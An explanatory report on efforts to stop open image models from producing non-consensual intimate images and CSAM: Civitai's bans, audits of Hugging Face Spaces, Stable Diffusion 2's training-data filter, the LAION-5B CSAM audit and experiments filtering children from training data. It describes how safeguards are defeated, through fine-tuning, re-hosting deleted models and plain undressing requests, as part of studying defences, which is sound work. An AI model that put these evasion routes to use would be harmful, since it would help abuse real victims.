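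People began saving models before the ban on depicting real people took effect. Wang and colleagues found an archive site that indexes models from other hosts, publishes no content policy and exists partly to keep deleted models available. In their collection, 79 percent of the models this archive added in April 2025 arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai's new rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration of models and suggest that the rules influenced where developers published. A spike on a single day looks more like a few archivists copying models in bulk than thousands of developers deciding to move at once.

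After the May ban, users organised to save the models of real people and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where all of them broke the site's rule on consent. Kamachee and colleagues, citing 404 Media, write that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site whose file names clearly showed they were for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities.

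Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, and the archivists gave them little information that would prompt a report. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Of these collections, 62 percent had no description. A visitor browsing Hugging Face would see a list of file names, while visitors to the archive saw a full page with pictures and a download link. By May 2026 the archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed.

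Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai in 2024, and Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people on eight sites in 2026, but the difference does not measure the ban's effect because the two studies used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues took every model with a certain tag, while Wang and colleagues ran keyword searches and read descriptions, a method that misses files without descriptions. New uploads to Civitai in Wang and colleagues' broad category barely changed, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May, but this is weak evidence of the ban's effect because most of that category was adult content that Civitai still allowed. The ban removed the main public catalogue of models of real people, but nobody has counted how many of them people still use.

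### What the sites do in late 2026

Civitai split into two sites in April 2026. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that the original address became a safe-for-work site and mature content moved to a separate one, largely because of payment companies. The safe-for-work site takes credit cards. The other takes only cryptocurrency, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, an advertisement by Civitai's competitor Sogni. All seven sites with published rules that Wang and colleagues examined prohibit or restrict models of real people.

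Hugging Face still has rules but still struggles to enforce them. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model in June 2026 to read the source code of popular Hugging Face Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 percent of these Spaces checked the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. Those that checked the picture usually relied on Stable Diffusion's original safety checker from 2022. Bouchaud and Semenzin then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. Seven did so in response to a plain request.

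AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, with neutral names, to see what visitors wanted. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message without making a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were for undressing or sexualising a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent concerned a minor. Only 3.6 percent of all requests involved recognisable public figures.

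Bouchaud and Semenzin go too far in treating the 73 percent as a lower bound on the grounds that nothing about their Spaces invited sexual requests. They deliberately kept no record of who sent what, so a few persistent visitors may account for much of the total. They also could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people, and a week on a handful of new Spaces is too little to describe the whole site. The study is still strong evidence that people use free, simple tools to make NCII, and that they mostly target people who are not famous.

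Politicians reacted within days. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's High Commissioner for Children had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content online. In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its safeguards by 20 August. She noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and had said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform.

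That defence is only partly convincing. Spaces are programs by many developers, and one filter might not fit them all, but Hugging Face could require filters only in the tools that need them. AI Forensics, with far fewer resources, found the popular image-editing tools and reviewed their code automatically, and Hugging Face could do the same. Visitors could not remove the filters because Spaces run on a server.

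Enforcement remained patchy into the autumn, and not only for image models. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, which Nvidia had by then bought, had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others.

### Is moderation futile once the files exist?

Civitai deleted thousands of models, and volunteers put them back online elsewhere. One person can save a file, and a few hundred accounts were enough to preserve thousands. This history makes it easy to argue that one company's restraint achieves nothing if it only sends users to another. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

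They reply that most users are not determined. Many of the people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and having to make an extra effort may be enough to stop them. Their main evidence comes from digital piracy, where the files are also easy to copy and impossible to recall. They cite a 2023 review by Smith, which concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Danaher and colleagues (2017) found that users turn to legal sources when search engines rank pirate sites lower, even though pirated films remain available.

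The comparison with film piracy has weaknesses. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can rent it, and the studies measured that switch. There is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate, so a frustrated user may give up or may keep searching, and we cannot learn which from sales figures. One picture can also do great damage to the person it depicts, whereas a film studio loses only a little with each pirated copy. A measure that stops nine in ten casual users would be very successful against piracy, but here it would leave the tenth user's victim unprotected.

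Even so, the evidence about users supports making these tools harder to reach. AI Forensics' visitors typed requests for fake nudes into tools with neutral names, which suggests they had not found an archive of models and learned to run them at home. Millions reached nudify apps through YouTube and X. These people depend on someone else to host the model and build the page, and each of those services can refuse. Supply is also concentrated, as 2,804 people account for all of Civitai's celebrity models. Removing the busiest uploaders would slow the arrival of new models, though it would not erase their old files. New models matter because each new private victim requires either one of them or a tool that accepts photographs.

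Moderation has also worked better where a site looked for violations itself. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM, and was removing another 5 to 10 models a month. However, Wang and colleagues later placed 1,105 models across the eight sites in a category for minors in sexual contexts, based on their descriptions and without separating drawings from realistic styles. Still, Civitai evidently could keep one type of model rare while it let models of real women multiply.

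There is no count of victims, or even of pictures, from before and after a ban, so nobody can say how much abuse Civitai's decision prevented. The harm to lawful users is easier to see, since makers of adult content lost card payments and some of their hosts. A rule aimed at models of real people would spare most of these makers, so sites have good reason to write such rules before a payment company imposes broader ones.

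Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, to stop a file deleted from one host from reappearing on another. An uploader could defeat an exact match by altering the file slightly. The archivists have not needed to do this, and two of the collections on Hugging Face contained the same 9,982 files.

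## Stable Diffusion 2: sexual images filtered from the training data

For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data instead of relying on an optional program to block them. If the model had seen hardly any sexual images in training, users could not get it to make them just by leaving out a filter. OpenAI had already filtered the training data of an open model a year earlier, and its filter removed far more.

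### GLIDE, an open model trained without people

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) described an OpenAI text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters. They kept its weights private because they thought the model would make disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. Instead, they released a model with 300 million parameters, trained on pictures without people.

The researchers started with several hundred million pictures from the internet, filtered out those that contained people, and also removed some that showed violence or hate symbols. They then tested the model with prompts designed to get around the filtering, and it never produced a recognisable human. They concluded that the filter had missed too few pictures of people for the model to learn to generate them.

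Nichol and colleagues also tested what other people could do by combining GLIDE with existing tools. They connected it to a public program in which CLIP, which had learned from unfiltered data, steers the picture towards the prompt. The combination produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images. But CLIP did about as well with an older public image model, so releasing GLIDE gave people little they did not already have.

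The released model could still fill in a masked part of an existing photograph, and Nichol and colleagues said the potential for misusing this capability needed more study. The safety tests in the main part of their paper used prompts and combinations of models, but not fine-tuning on pictures of people, so they do not show how hard it would have been to make the model generate people again.

The filter also left OpenAI's model unable to draw people. OpenAI could accept that in a small model for researchers, but Stability AI wanted version 2 to be a general tool for artists and app builders, so it needed a narrower filter.

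### How Stability AI filtered the pictures

Version 2, like version 1, was trained on LAION-5B, a dataset that the non-profit LAION had assembled from the web. Schuhmann (2022) describes it as 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and captions, with scores from an automatic NSFW detector. LAION distributed links to the pictures, and each developer downloaded them from the original sites.

The detector is a classifier built on CLIP that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a picture is unsafe. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers removed pictures that scored above 0.1. They also removed pictures with a low score from a second program, which predicts how attractive people will find a picture. They trained the new model from scratch on the remaining pictures, so it retained nothing that version 1 had learned about sexual images.

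A limit of 0.1 is strict. Suppose, with invented scores, that the detector gives a mountain landscape 0.01, a family on a beach 0.30 and a pornographic photograph 0.99. Only the landscape stays in the training data, even though the beach photo's score means it is more likely harmless than not. The Stability AI card calls this setting "conservative". OpenAI had made the same trade-off for DALL-E 2.

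Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, explained the filtering to users on Discord by writing that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). One of the two had to be removed because a model trained on both could combine them to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Mostaque's argument explains why a developer should remove one of the two, but not which one. Removing sexual images has the advantage that it also hinders fake nudes of adults, which removing children would not. It also takes something away from adults who want to make lawful erotic art, and many of them were already using version 1. (The opposite choice, removing the children, is the subject of a later experiment.)

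### The protest

Users objected within hours. Some complained that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for deliberately weakening something. Another called the change censorship and said users should have the choice. A moderator of the pornography group Unstable Diffusion compared the model to a paintbrush, which does not limit what an artist can paint.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Mostaque replied that nobody had given him a comprehensible reason to publish a model that included both sexual content and children. He also pointed out that users could fine-tune the sexual content back in. He likened the model to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings, and said that adding material to a trained model was much easier than taking it out.

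The second reply may have reassured artists, but it was also an admission of the safeguard's weakness. The model could still depict children, so anyone who fine-tuned it on sexual images would have a model that could depict both, the combination Mostaque wanted to avoid. His filter only meant that Stability AI did not supply that combination ready-made, and that people who wanted it had to do some work.

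Other users were calmer. They told each other that somebody would soon add the missing material to version 2, and that its release did not affect the copies of version 1 they already had.

### Version 2.1 and the looser limit

The filter also removed many pictures of clothed people. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was good at buildings, landscapes and wildlife, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company released version 2.1 less than two weeks after 2.0 and said the filter was now less aggressive but still removed adult content.

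According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the developers trained the finished 2.0 model for another 220,000 steps with the filter's limit loosened from 0.1 to 0.98. The original training had taken 1.4 million steps, so the looser limit applied to about 14 percent of the total. They also trained the higher-resolution version for another 155,000 steps at the looser limit.

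With the limit at 0.98, the developers dropped a picture only if the detector rated it almost certainly unsafe. This brought back the beach scene from the example, along with any picture that scored 0.95. The amount of sexual material that returned depends on how many explicit pictures scored between 0.1 and 0.98, a number that Stability AI's announcement does not give. The company said that the filter still removed adult content. That may be true of the most obvious pornography, but the setting is too loose to assume that it removed nearly everything.

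Version 2.1's documentation made the looser limit easy to miss. The model's entry in Microsoft's AI model catalogue, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the limit as 0.98 in its opening description, but its paragraph on training data still gives 0.1 and describes it as conservative. An app developer who read only that paragraph would have thought the training data was filtered much more strictly than it was.

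Stability AI had angry users and was competing with the free earlier version of its model, and it chose a quick fix. It could perhaps have kept the strict filter and given some of the remaining pictures more weight in training, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E 2, or chosen a limit between the two extremes.

### The other change: a new text encoder

Users also noticed that version 2 was worse at imitating particular artists. The name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist, had become popular in prompts, but adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer produced images much like his paintings. Photorealistic pictures of celebrities were also harder to make. Many users assumed that Stability AI had removed these artists' work and pictures of celebrities from the training data along with the pornography.

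Mostaque told The Verge that there had been "no specific filtering of artists". He blamed the new text encoder. Version 2 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with Stability AI's support, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. OpenAI had not disclosed CLIP's training data, but Mostaque said that it had contained "loads of celebrities and artists" and that LAION's did not. Fortune (2022) also attributed the effect on sexual images to the cleaned data and the effect on names to the encoder.

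The explanation is plausible because the denoising network receives only the encoder's representation of a name. If "Greg Rutkowski" rarely appeared in the captions used to train an encoder, the encoder turns the name into numbers that have little to do with that artist. The network may then have difficulty connecting the name with Rutkowski's paintings, even if many of them are in its training data.

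But the encoder was probably not the only cause. Version 2.1 kept the new encoder, yet Stability AI said that it brought back many of the old prompts and was better at people, art styles and popular culture. Version 2.1 had also had more training, so the filter may not be the only cause either. Still, a filter that removes many images of people will also remove images of celebrities, whether or not the developer intends it.

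Version 2's weaker response to names was a second obstacle to making NCII, though Stability AI had not presented it as a safety measure. Someone who wanted a fake nude of an actress now had a model that was bad at generating nudes and could not reliably reproduce her likeness from her name. Personalizing the model on a few photographs could supply the likeness, but not the ability to generate nudes. Evidence that people made little abusive material with version 2 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the data filter.

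### What the Civitai counts show

Kamachee and colleagues counted the retrained models tagged NSFW on Civitai and found 37,075 for version 1, 186 for version 2, and 19,015 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. They call version 2 an empirical success for data filtering.

They also give the ratio of NSFW models to the rest, which they label SFW ("safe for work"). Dividing the number of NSFW models by this ratio gives the approximate number of SFW models.

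| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-tagged models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW models for each SFW model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| SFW models (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| NSFW share of all models (calculated) | 33% | 17% | 41% |

People made far fewer models of any kind with version 2 than with version 1: 99.5 percent fewer NSFW models and 98.8 percent fewer SFW models. At version 1's ratio of NSFW to SFW models, version 2 would have had about 456 NSFW models alongside its 930 SFW ones. It had 186, which is 59 percent fewer, a substantial difference but a much smaller one than the raw counts suggest.

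The 59 percent may underestimate the effect of filtering, because the filter may also have driven away people who made SFW models. Many hobbyists make both SFW and NSFW models, and a model that draws people badly is less useful for portraits and superheroes as well as for nudes. One Reddit user, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, wrote that the community had abandoned version 2 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". If that were the only reason, filtering would account for most of the 99.5 percent.

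People also had other reasons to stay with version 1. Their prompts no longer worked well with version 2's new encoder, and a LoRA made for version 1 did not work with version 2. Version 1 was free and already installed, and Stability AI could not switch it off. The community later moved to SDXL in large numbers, which suggests that the trouble of switching was not decisive by itself, though SDXL may have been enough of an improvement to be worth the trouble. The counts cannot separate these causes, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' design and community preferences may have contributed.

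Searches for pictures on Civitai show an even steeper fall. Three search terms for sexual content returned 128 results for version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL. (The site stops counting at 100,000 per term.) Without matching figures for SFW pictures, these numbers can't be corrected for version 2's general unpopularity.

The counts also cover all sexual content, most of which is not NCII, and they measure use of each version, not the total across versions. A person who tried version 2, disliked it and went back to version 1 lowers the count for version 2 without making any less sexual material. The filter would have reduced the total only if it made some people give up on making sexual images, and the figures do not show whether anyone did.

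### In what sense did the filter fail?

People often cite Stable Diffusion 2 as proof that filtering the training data does not work for open models. They may mean that the model could still draw some explicit pictures, that people restored the ability by fine-tuning, or that people avoided the filtered model altogether. The strength of the evidence varies greatly among these claims.

Stable Diffusion 2 probably kept some ability to make sexual images, because no detector is perfect and LAION-5B is enormous. If 50 million of its pictures were explicit and the detector missed 1 percent (both figures are invented), half a million would have stayed in the training data. The looser limit in version 2.1 can only have raised the number. But the users whom Kamachee and colleagues quote described version 2.0 as poor at sexual content or incapable of it, and they had every incentive to test it. Although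 their comments are not measurements, they suggest that any remaining ability was of little use to them.

Some app builders may have trusted the filtering too much. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, a user who ran a Twitter bot noticed that the separate safety checker seemed to be off by default in version 2.0 and asked how to turn it back on. Another user had thought the new model was inherently safe for work. An output filter is still worth having for a bot that posts pictures publicly, because it can catch what the data filter missed.

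Fine-tuning could add sexual content to version 2. Mostaque recommended it to his critics, and the 186 NSFW-tagged models on Civitai are evidence that people did it, although the tag does not indicate how explicit a model is. There is no measurement of how much effort it took. The small number of models may suggest that it was harder than switching to another model, but it does not show that version 2 was tamper-resistant, because people had little reason to retrain it while version 1 was available.

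The best-supported finding is that users avoided the filtered model. Civitai has about 200 times as many NSFW models for version 1 as for version 2. In December 2023, more than a year after version 1.5 was released, Stanford researchers called it the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery" and attributed this to dissatisfaction with the more heavily filtered versions. Users could keep using the earlier model without having to defeat version 2's filter. This could have been predicted by comparing the new release with what people already had, as OpenAI did for GLIDE.

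Stability AI itself also moved back towards less filtering. The company's own documents give the new limit for version 2.1, but the change in SDXL has to be inferred. The SDXL technical report gave no details about NSFW content in the training data, and Kamachee and colleagues concluded from the rise in NSFW use that the company "appears to have reverted" to training on such content. Fine-tuning by users could explain part of that rise, because SDXL's popularity attracted people willing to retrain it. Still, SDXL's ratio of 0.69 was higher even than version 1's, so it is hard to believe that its filter was as strict as version 2.0's.

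Stable Diffusion 2 is therefore weak evidence against filtering as a technique, because hardly anyone tested the filter. It is better evidence that the order of releases matters. When a developer releases a filtered model three months after an unfiltered one, users who find the new model worse for their purposes can keep using the old one. The filter might have achieved much more if Stability AI had applied it to version 1, because users would have had no unfiltered version to go back to.

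### The LAION-5B audit

A year after version 2, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, the data behind both versions. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images, and further ones that outside organisations confirmed. Press reports put the total at more than 1,000.

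Possessing such material is a crime, so the researchers had to search without looking at it. They relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints calculated from image files. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes from images they have already identified. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, but Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also recognise a resized or slightly altered copy. Thiel also found candidates missing from the databases by using classifiers and searching for pictures that resembled those already found. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported the links to child-protection centres in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where possible. Some of the images came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

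A thousand images among 5.85 billion is about one in six million. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group nevertheless thought the images probably influenced what the models could produce and repeated the harm to real victims, some of whom appeared many times. The harm to victims doesn't depend on how small the share is. The images' influence on the models is harder to establish, because a model can also produce such images by combining concepts, so deleting the thousand images would not have made version 1 safe.

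Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). This is a serious answer for version 2.0, because a detector with its threshold set to 0.1 would probably have removed most abuse images along with the pornography. It is weaker for version 1.5, which was only lightly filtered and which people were using to make explicit pictures.

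### Can anyone recall a dataset or a model?

LAION took its datasets offline as soon as the findings came out, "in an abundance of caution". But it had published links to the pictures, so each user had downloaded their own copies, which no central host could delete. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it.

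In August 2024, eight months later, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had worked with Stanford and with anti-abuse organisations in Canada and the United Kingdom to find and remove the links. Thiel praised the improvement. Replacing a dataset can work reasonably well, since researchers starting a new project have no reason to prefer a version with illegal pictures. But it does not change the models that developers have already trained on the old version.

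Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The same week, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its official page on Hugging Face. The model had been there for 22 months, including the eight months since the audit.

Stability AI had tried to have version 1.5 taken down much earlier, asking Hugging Face to remove it when Runway published it in October 2022. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, the public discussion of that request, users celebrated when Mostaque announced on Discord that the company had withdrawn it. The dispute was about which company had the right to release the model and was unrelated to the later audit. If the request had stood, copies would already have been circulating, but far fewer people would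 have built tools around the official page.

By August 2024, many people had the model, and their licence was irrevocable. Kamachee and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper that people still commonly used Stable Diffusion models trained on the original LAION data, and Civitai still listed tens of thousands of models derived from version 1. Runway's withdrawal made the original harder for newcomers to find, and it meant the company no longer officially offered a model that Thiel wanted withdrawn. There is no sign that it affected existing use much.

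On 14 November 2025, users reported that Stability AI's official pages for versions 2 and 2.1 had also stopped working, according to *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a help thread on Hugging Face's forum. The reason was unclear. A program that looked up its settings on the official page stopped working, so the removal did cause some trouble for people without a saved copy. But when a user asked what had happened, the replies included a list of unofficial copies and instructions for backing them up. Microsoft's catalogue also listed version 2.1 as generally available.

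## A controlled test of filtering one concept from training data

Stable Diffusion 2 had a new text encoder as well as filtered training data, so its history can't show the effect of filtering alone. In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues published a more controlled comparison. They trained pairs of image models from scratch, with the same starting weights and the same order of pictures, but removed as many pictures of children as they could find from the training data of one model in each pair. They concluded that this kind of filtering gives closed models only limited protection and open models "no protection". Their experiments support the first claim well. The second holds for people willing to retrain a model, but the experiments did not examine how many people are willing to do so.

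### The advice behind the experiment

The idea of removing images of children from training data comes from child-safety organisations. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched principles for generative AI and secured commitments from several large companies, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025). A longer document, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), lists measures for putting the principles into practice. Stability AI, Civitai and Hugging Face helped write it.

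One measure asks developers of open image models to "make best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content, because a model may combine the two. Thorn rates the expected effect as "significant", the higher of its two grades, but says only that misuse will become "more difficult", whether people use the model as released or fine-tune it first. The measure should also make a model less likely to produce an abusive picture in response to an innocent prompt. Thorn warns that cleaning the data too thoroughly could make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

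The companies pledged to follow the principles, under which developers should remove abuse material from their training data and address the risk of mixing children with adult sexual content. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, for example, commits the company to the principles and to yearly progress reports. Keeping children and sexual content apart is one of the more specific measures, which Thorn describes as steps developers "may take". The advice is still current. In the same month as Creţu and colleagues' study, Thorn (2025) announced a newer protocol, written with the UK AI Security Institute, that also covers model training.

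Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Creţu and colleagues instead removed images of children, because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition included drawings and pictures that show only part of a child's body, since a model might learn a child's shape from a sculpture and skin from a photograph. They wanted a less drastic filter than the one OpenAI had used for GLIDE, which removed all images of people.

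### Finding the children

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in pictures, using 10,000 captioned web pictures of people that annotators had checked. Searching the captions for "child" or "children" found only about 11 percent of the pictures with children, because a caption like "picnic by the lake" doesn't mention who was there. A language model that read the captions found 59 percent, and a vision-language model that looked at the pictures found 88 percent. The best method found 93.9 percent by giving the vision-language model both picture and caption and adding a search for hundreds of words related to children.

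That method also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures that showed people but no children, so nearly two thirds of the pictures it flagged were false alarms. The word search caused some of these errors because it matched "brat" inside "celebration". More than half of the pictures in the full dataset, CC3M, contain no people, and the filter removed 27 percent of the total.

A detector that misses 6.1 percent of the pictures of children can leave many of them in a large dataset. CC3M has about 2.3 million pictures, and Creţu and colleagues estimate that 9,800 pictures of children stayed in it after filtering. Commercial datasets are far larger. If a dataset had a billion pictures and 7 percent of them showed a child, as in CC3M, the same detector would miss about 4.3 million of the 70 million pictures of children. LAION-5B is nearly six times the size of that hypothetical dataset.

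In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person or art style a model must be trained on before it can imitate them. Training many models on different numbers of pictures would have cost millions of dollars, so they took existing versions of Stable Diffusion and compared hundreds of names that appeared in the training data anywhere from a few to many thousands of times. The models began to produce recognisable imitations once a person or style had appeared in roughly 200 to 600 pictures. This method assumes that one face is about as easy to learn as another.

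The threshold for a single face may not apply to a category as broad as "child", but 4.3 million is thousands of times higher. A detector would have to find more than 99.999 percent of the pictures of children in the billion-picture example to leave fewer than 600.

Better detection also takes longer. Creţu and colleagues' second dataset, LAION-Face, had 34 million pictures with human faces. The most accurate method they tested on it relied on commercial online services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, or almost 33 years, to check every picture. They instead used the same detector as for CC3M, which found only 87.3 percent of the children and left about 519,000 pictures of children in the dataset.

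### A child wearing glasses

Making CSAM to test a filter would be illegal and unethical, so Creţu and colleagues measured how easily each model could produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses to stand in for sexual content because glasses, like nudity, can affect whether a viewer recognises the person as a child.

A group of 1,135 people recruited online judged the pictures, with at least three people rating each one. The seven-point scale ran from very confident that the picture did not show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. A rating of at least "slightly confident" that it did counted as a success, and the average success rate, r, is the chance that a single generated picture succeeds.

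The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − r)^n

Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the smallest number of tries, n, that gives at least a 95 percent chance of one or more successes. If the chance of success on each try, r, is 0.3, the chance that eight tries all fail is 0.7^8, or about 0.058. That leaves a 94.2 percent chance of at least one success, just short of the target. A ninth try raises it to 96.0 percent, so n is 9.

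The number of tries rises slowly at first as the success rate falls. A success rate of 1 percent requires 299 tries, and a rate of one in a thousand requires 2,995. At five seconds a picture, 2,995 tries would take a home computer about four hours. A filter therefore has to make success extremely rare before it stops someone patient. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose a time limit, such as 20 years, and check whether any retraining plus all the tries would take longer.

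### What filtering changed

In the models as released, the filter lowered raters' confidence that they were looking at a child wearing glasses by more than two points on the seven-point scale. But the filtered models still needed at most 12 tries, which means more than one picture in five succeeded.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Tries with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Tries when a program searched for better prompts | 9 | 7 |
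| Tries after fine-tuning the filtered model | one more than unfiltered | same as unfiltered |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered and fine-tuned | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Someone who makes 12 tries on a closed service gives the company 12 chances to notice and suspend the account, although a determined person can open several accounts. The same 12 tries take about a minute on a user's own computer.

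Brief fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, without any special attention to glasses, removed nearly all of the added difficulty. The raters' confidence remained slightly lower than for the unfiltered models, a difference of one try at most. Creţu and colleagues also personalized both kinds of model on three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected, so neither model had learned their faces. Five members of the research group found the filtered models about as good as the unfiltered ones at showing the right child with glasses. With so few children and raters, the test could have missed a small effect.

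The filter's most lasting effect was to make the generated children look older. In the successful pictures, they looked seven to eight years older when the model was trained on filtered data, after adjusting for style and quality. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 years for LAION-Face. The detector may have missed teenagers more often than toddlers, and a model trained on few images of children may rely on features learned from adults.

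Because of this shift, the count of tries understates what the filter did. Twelve tries were enough to get a picture of someone who looked under 18, but an apparent 17-year-old counts the same as a much younger child, and a picture of a young child would probably have taken more tries. The output is still unacceptable, since sexual images of a 15-year-old are also CSAM.

### A perfect filter

Creţu and colleagues also asked whether better detection would solve the problem. They couldn't build a perfect filter for images of children, so they looked for a concept the model could not have seen in training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from August 2022, and the Pokémon character Sprigatito, a green cartoon cat, first appeared in a game that November. The model's training data therefore excludes Sprigatito as completely as a perfect filter would.

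The model couldn't draw Sprigatito from a prompt, whether the prompt named the character or described it. After fine-tuning on a small collection of pictures, the model could draw the character and succeeded in adding glasses to it in 87 of 100 attempts.

The name might have helped, because "gatito" means "little cat" in Spanish and the model had already learned the concept of a cat. Creţu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled. At first the model learned the character but could not reliably combine it with glasses. More extensive fine-tuning raised the result to 85 out of 100, so the original name was not essential.

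The test confirms that keeping a concept out of the training data does not stop a model from learning it later. It is weaker evidence of how much work relearning takes. Sprigatito looks much the same in every picture, while children differ in age, build and appearance, so a broad category might take more examples. A model that had never seen a child would still know what adults look like, however, just as Stable Diffusion knew cats. (Experiments with filtered text, covered later, found more resistance to retraining in language models.)

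### Playgrounds, women and mothers

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes whatever else is in them. Creţu and colleagues checked for this by prompting models trained on filtered and unfiltered data for images of a playground, a woman and a mother, 50 times each.

Filtering made playgrounds much harder to generate with the LAION-Face model, but its effect on the CC3M model was too small to distinguish from chance. This is probably because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most faces at a playground are children's. CC3M also has pictures of empty playgrounds, which the filter was less likely to remove.

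Mothers looked older with both datasets, by about 12 years for CC3M and 9 for LAION-Face. A filter that removes mothers photographed with their children leaves a larger share of pictures showing women whose children have grown up. The CC3M model also got better at producing a recognisable adult woman when prompted for a mother, perhaps because fewer children appeared in the training pictures.

The results for "woman" were milder. Raters' age estimates did not change significantly with either dataset, although Creţu and colleagues' introduction lists young women among the things that became harder to generate. The LAION-Face model produced more paintings and other stylised pictures of women and mothers.

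A more precise detector removed only some of the side effects. For LAION-Face, Creţu and colleagues tried one that found almost as many children but cut false alarms from 18 percent to 8 percent. Mothers no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer looked more like paintings. But a more precise filter for CC3M produced more stylised mothers and made playgrounds harder to generate, which the original filter had not done to a significant degree. Some of the damage therefore comes from removing images of children, not only from false alarms.

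Developers could easily miss these changes. A standard measure of overall picture quality showed no significant difference in six of eight comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models. Creţu and colleagues also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they did not measure this. They expect that models trained on larger datasets would draw playgrounds easily again, because more pictures of playgrounds would survive the filter, but would still depict mothers in a skewed way.

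### Does an open model get no protection?

Filtering gives almost no protection against someone prepared to fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning, filtered models needed at most one extra try, and the Sprigatito test suggests that even perfect detection would not have prevented relearning. One person can also fine-tune a model and share the result as a small file. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence against CSAM has to assume an attacker who will fine-tune, because the people who make it already break the law, can pool their money and may be in no hurry.

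The models tested were small, but Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work worse, if anything, in commercial models, because a larger dataset leaves more missed pictures and a stronger model makes better use of them. They see support for this in their own results, where the model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-Face, needed 9 tries instead of 12. But the detector also performed worse on that dataset. They estimate that children made up about 2.1 percent of the pictures left in LAION-Face and 0.6 percent of those left in CC3M, which could explain the difference without any effect of size.

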